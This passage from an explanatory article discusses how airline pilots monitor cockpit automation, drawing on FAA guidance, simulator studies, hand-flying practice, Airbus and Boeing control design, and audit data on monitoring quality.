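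One captain reported the kind of error the guide's advice is meant to prevent. His first officer was flying a wide-body aircraft by hand, descending to 1,800 metres. With 1,000 or 2,000 feet left to descend, the controller changed their runway. The captain looked down to reprogram the computer and find the new chart on a tablet he was still learning to use, and the aircraft went below its assigned height. Had he followed the guide, he would have left the computer alone until they were level, or told the controller they could not accept the change.

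Airlines can also remove distractions that their own procedures create, which is more dependable than asking pilots to ignore them. The FAA describes one airline that required its pilots to make a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, when they were likely to receive a new altitude or radio frequency. The airline dropped the requirement.

It is realistic to accept that pilots will sometimes look away. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) told a pilots' union that nobody can sustain attention on the flight path throughout a working day. They acknowledged that no numbers exist for how often pilots should look, and advised looking often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes unmanageable. Calm periods can also end without warning. One crew in level cruise missed a 60-degree turn while reading the manual together to stop a lavatory leak, and went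 15 to 20 miles off course.

Some evidence supports concentrating on climbs and descents. The guide's working group analysed 188 reports from one US airline in which pilots described monitoring errors, and 66% of the errors occurred during climb, descent, approach or landing. However, pilots may be more likely to notice and report errors in those phases because the consequences appear sooner.

### Speaking up and taking over

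A pilot who notices a deviation still has to get the other pilot to correct it. The FAA recommends first pointing out the problem, then suggesting what to do, and then taking the controls if necessary. For example, the pilot monitoring might say "one dot high", meaning one mark above the glide path on the display, and the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and return to the glide path. If the pilot flying ignores two such challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring takes control and goes around.

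A fixed rule makes it easier for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, because the airline has already made the decision. To make it even easier, the guide suggests that the pilot flying ask for the challenge in advance ("Remind me to descend if it looks like I'm going to miss that target"). But two challenges, with a pause for an answer after each, could take ten seconds, and the Amsterdam crew had only 24 seconds between the speed falling below its selected value and the stall warning.

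The FAA found accidents and incidents in which one pilot took over from the other and both ended up flying, with neither monitoring. The pilot who takes over knows why, but the other may be too startled to start monitoring. The FAA therefore wants crews to practise sudden changes of role in the simulator.

In the 188 airline reports, the pilot monitoring eventually found the resulting error about a third of the time, and air traffic control found it in another third. This shows that a controller, who has separate information, is a valuable backup. Monitoring had already failed at least once in every case, so the reports can't be used to estimate how many errors pilots catch straight away.

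### Hand-flying and the skills that fade

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually around take-off and landing. The FAA encourages airlines to let them hand-fly more when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The captain should consider the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience, because hand-flying makes more work for the other pilot. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence for them. Opinions differ on how much practice is enough.

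The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, according to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014). The researchers first turned off the autopilot, so the pilots had to follow the computer's steering cues by hand. They then turned off the cues, and finally the remaining automation, so the pilots had to keep track of their position in their heads. They also made the airspeed indicator, altimeter or heading indicator fail.

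The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble working out where they were and what should come next. They were fairly good at noticing a failed instrument but poor at investigating what was wrong with it. Casner compared the physical skills to riding a bicycle, but said that pilots lose the thinking skills if they don't use them.

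The experiment doesn't quite prove that, because it measured the pilots' skills at only one point in their careers. Some of them may never have been good at the tasks they found hard. The difference between the two kinds of skill is still useful to airlines. A pilot who flies by hand while following the computer's steering cues is mostly practising the skill that lasts. To practise the other, the pilot also has to turn off the cues and work from raw data, which is one of the combinations the FAA recommends.

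Casner's team asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. In a related experiment with 18 pilots, also published in 2014, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler compared two levels of automation. With more automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%, leaving about a fifth of thoughts unrelated to the flight in either case. The pilots' minds wandered more when the flight was going to plan (21% of thoughts) than when they were in difficulty (7%). Automation seems to have freed pilots to think ahead, as its designers hoped. The risk is that pilots' minds may also wander when a flight only seems to be going to plan.

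Some pilots have developed habits to stay involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, and 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Several said they deliberately distrusted the automation. One assumed that the autopilot would fail to level off every time, and another treated it like "a bad copilot". Others chose simpler modes that needed more attention, or read each mode change aloud. One ran through a list of checks at every change of course, speed or height, including the time, the turn and the throttles.

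The list is probably more useful than general suspicion because it specifies what the pilot should look at and when. But the pilots were describing their own habits, perhaps too favorably because the survey was about complacency, and Bhana did not test whether pilots with these habits caught more errors.

Private pilots have received similar advice. On 16 November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US government and industry group, published a briefing on accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. General aviation has about 40 such accidents a year, and around half are fatal, according to *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026). The committee warned that an autopilot can hide a build-up of ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor by holding the aircraft steady, and that some autopilots cannot compare the aircraft's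 position with the terrain. It urged pilots to fly by hand regularly and to know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

The warning about ice agrees with the Delft experiment. It is harder to judge how many accidents the advice would prevent, because Walsh does not report how often automation played a part. In a study of 41 of these accidents, 11 pilots had been flying by sight and continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. A pilot who has strayed into cloud may well be safer with the autopilot on.

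### Airbus and Boeing

Pilots' ability to override the computers, and what they feel through the controls, depend partly on the manufacturer. On modern Airbus airliners, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, these computers block any command that would stall the aircraft or bank it beyond 67 degrees. On the Boeing 777 and 787, which also use electrical signals, the controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but pilots can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough.

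Airbus's choice protects a crew who misjudge the aircraft's limits or panic, while Boeing's lets the crew override the computer if it is wrong. Qantas 72 shows the drawback of a firm limit, because the captain could not immediately overrule the computers. But in the 737 MAX crashes, software on a Boeing aircraft kept moving the tail surface until pulling on the control column was no longer enough. The pilots could cut power to the tail's motor with two switches, but they first had to work out what was happening.

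Boeing and Airbus also differ in which cockpit controls move. On a Boeing, the autopilot moves both control columns and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Airbus sidesticks stay still while the autopilot flies, and one pilot's stick does not move with the other's. The thrust levers also stay still while the computer changes the thrust, so pilots have to read the thrust from a display.

Sidesticks that do not move together became an issue after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the A330's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and kept pulling for most of the descent. His colleagues could not easily see what he was doing with his stick. Linked control columns would have made it more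 obvious. Gulfstream has since built business jets with linked sidesticks.

Moving controls don't guarantee that pilots will notice a change either. At Amsterdam, the thrust levers sat at idle between the two pilots for more than 80 seconds before the stall warning. The Delft icing results suggest that movement helps most when a pilot has a hand on the control. It is hard to tell from accident rates which maker's approach is safer, because the makers' aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators.

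### Practising failures in the simulator

US airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without a reliable airspeed reading. The pilots set a nose angle and engine thrust known to give a safe speed, then work out which instruments they can trust. The FAA also recommends practising partial failures, failures with no checklist, and failures of the sensors that supply the automation. It wants crews to continue to a landing, because stopping once the aircraft is steady leaves out much of the difficulty.

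Older training was often predictable. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their real skill. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested this with 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when a stall, a sudden wind change or an engine failure came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. In a small 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had practised with unpredictable, varied failures coped better with a later surprise than those who had practised with predictable ones.

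These changes bring airline training closer to the Berlin experiments, in which students who had practised with a failing aid caught more of its later failures. But the Berlin students met failures during routine work, when nothing in the aid's behaviour suggested one was coming, whereas pilots in a simulator expect something to break. Many simulator failures also begin with an alarm, so pilots practise responding to failures but get little practice in detecting them.

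Practice in Berlin improved only the matching kind of check, so an airline's training would need to include an alarm that fails to sound, a false diagnosis, and a sensor that is wrong without being flagged. The Amsterdam failure would be a good exercise for the last of these. An instructor could feed the autothrottle a false height during an otherwise ordinary approach and see whether the crew notice the falling speed before any warning. Airlines can't train pilots for every possible malfunction, as the FAA points out, but they could cover each of these three kinds in turn.

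### Whether monitoring has improved

The largest body of evidence comes from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and rate the crew. The guide reports on more than 15,000 observations from 70 such audits around the world. Observers rated the monitoring of about 78% of crews as good or outstanding. They also counted the errors that crews handled badly, and flights on which the aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed or altitude:

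| Monitoring before take-off | Mishandled errors per flight | Flights with an undesired aircraft state |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.1 | 66% |
| Marginal | 1.3 | 51% |
| Good | 0.7 | 35% |
| Outstanding | 0.7 | 34% |

The guide's introduction says that crews rated poor or marginal mishandled three times as many errors as the better crews, but that is true only of the poor crews. The guide acknowledges that tiredness or overwork could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The same observer also rated the crew and counted the errors, so an observer who had just seen a crew mishandle something may have marked down its monitoring. The figures are a reason to take monitoring seriously, but they don't show that training a poor crew would make it a good one.

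Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member who had worked on monitoring since the 1990s, said in a talk that what the industry had done "hasn't had widespread effects on improving monitoring" (Sumwalt, 2013). He spoke before the FAA issued its training rule, so his assessment doesn't cover what airlines have done since.

*Effects of Online Training on Aircrew Monitoring Behaviors* describes a field study in which researchers filmed two groups of pilots during simulator approaches and counted specific monitoring behaviours. Inexpensive online training improved the pilots' knowledge and behaviour.

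In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues gave 19 first officers from a major US airline a one-hour training session between two sets of simulated flights. The session taught pilots to decide what they most needed to know next, look for the evidence and then work out how to respond, rather than to follow a scanning pattern. The researchers scored whether the pilots identified and resolved problems during the flights, such as a change to an unsuitable mode, and found "modest but significant improvements".

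Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the pilots had already flown one set of problems and all 19 took the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers had also chosen volunteers they thought likely to benefit, mostly pilots in their first five years at the airline. The result is still promising for an hour of training, and NASA has continued with the method. Billman (2025) describes a tutorial that teaches pilots to monitor by asking questions and testing expectations. A stronger trial would give half the pilots different training of the same length, and test both groups again when they return to the simulator months later.
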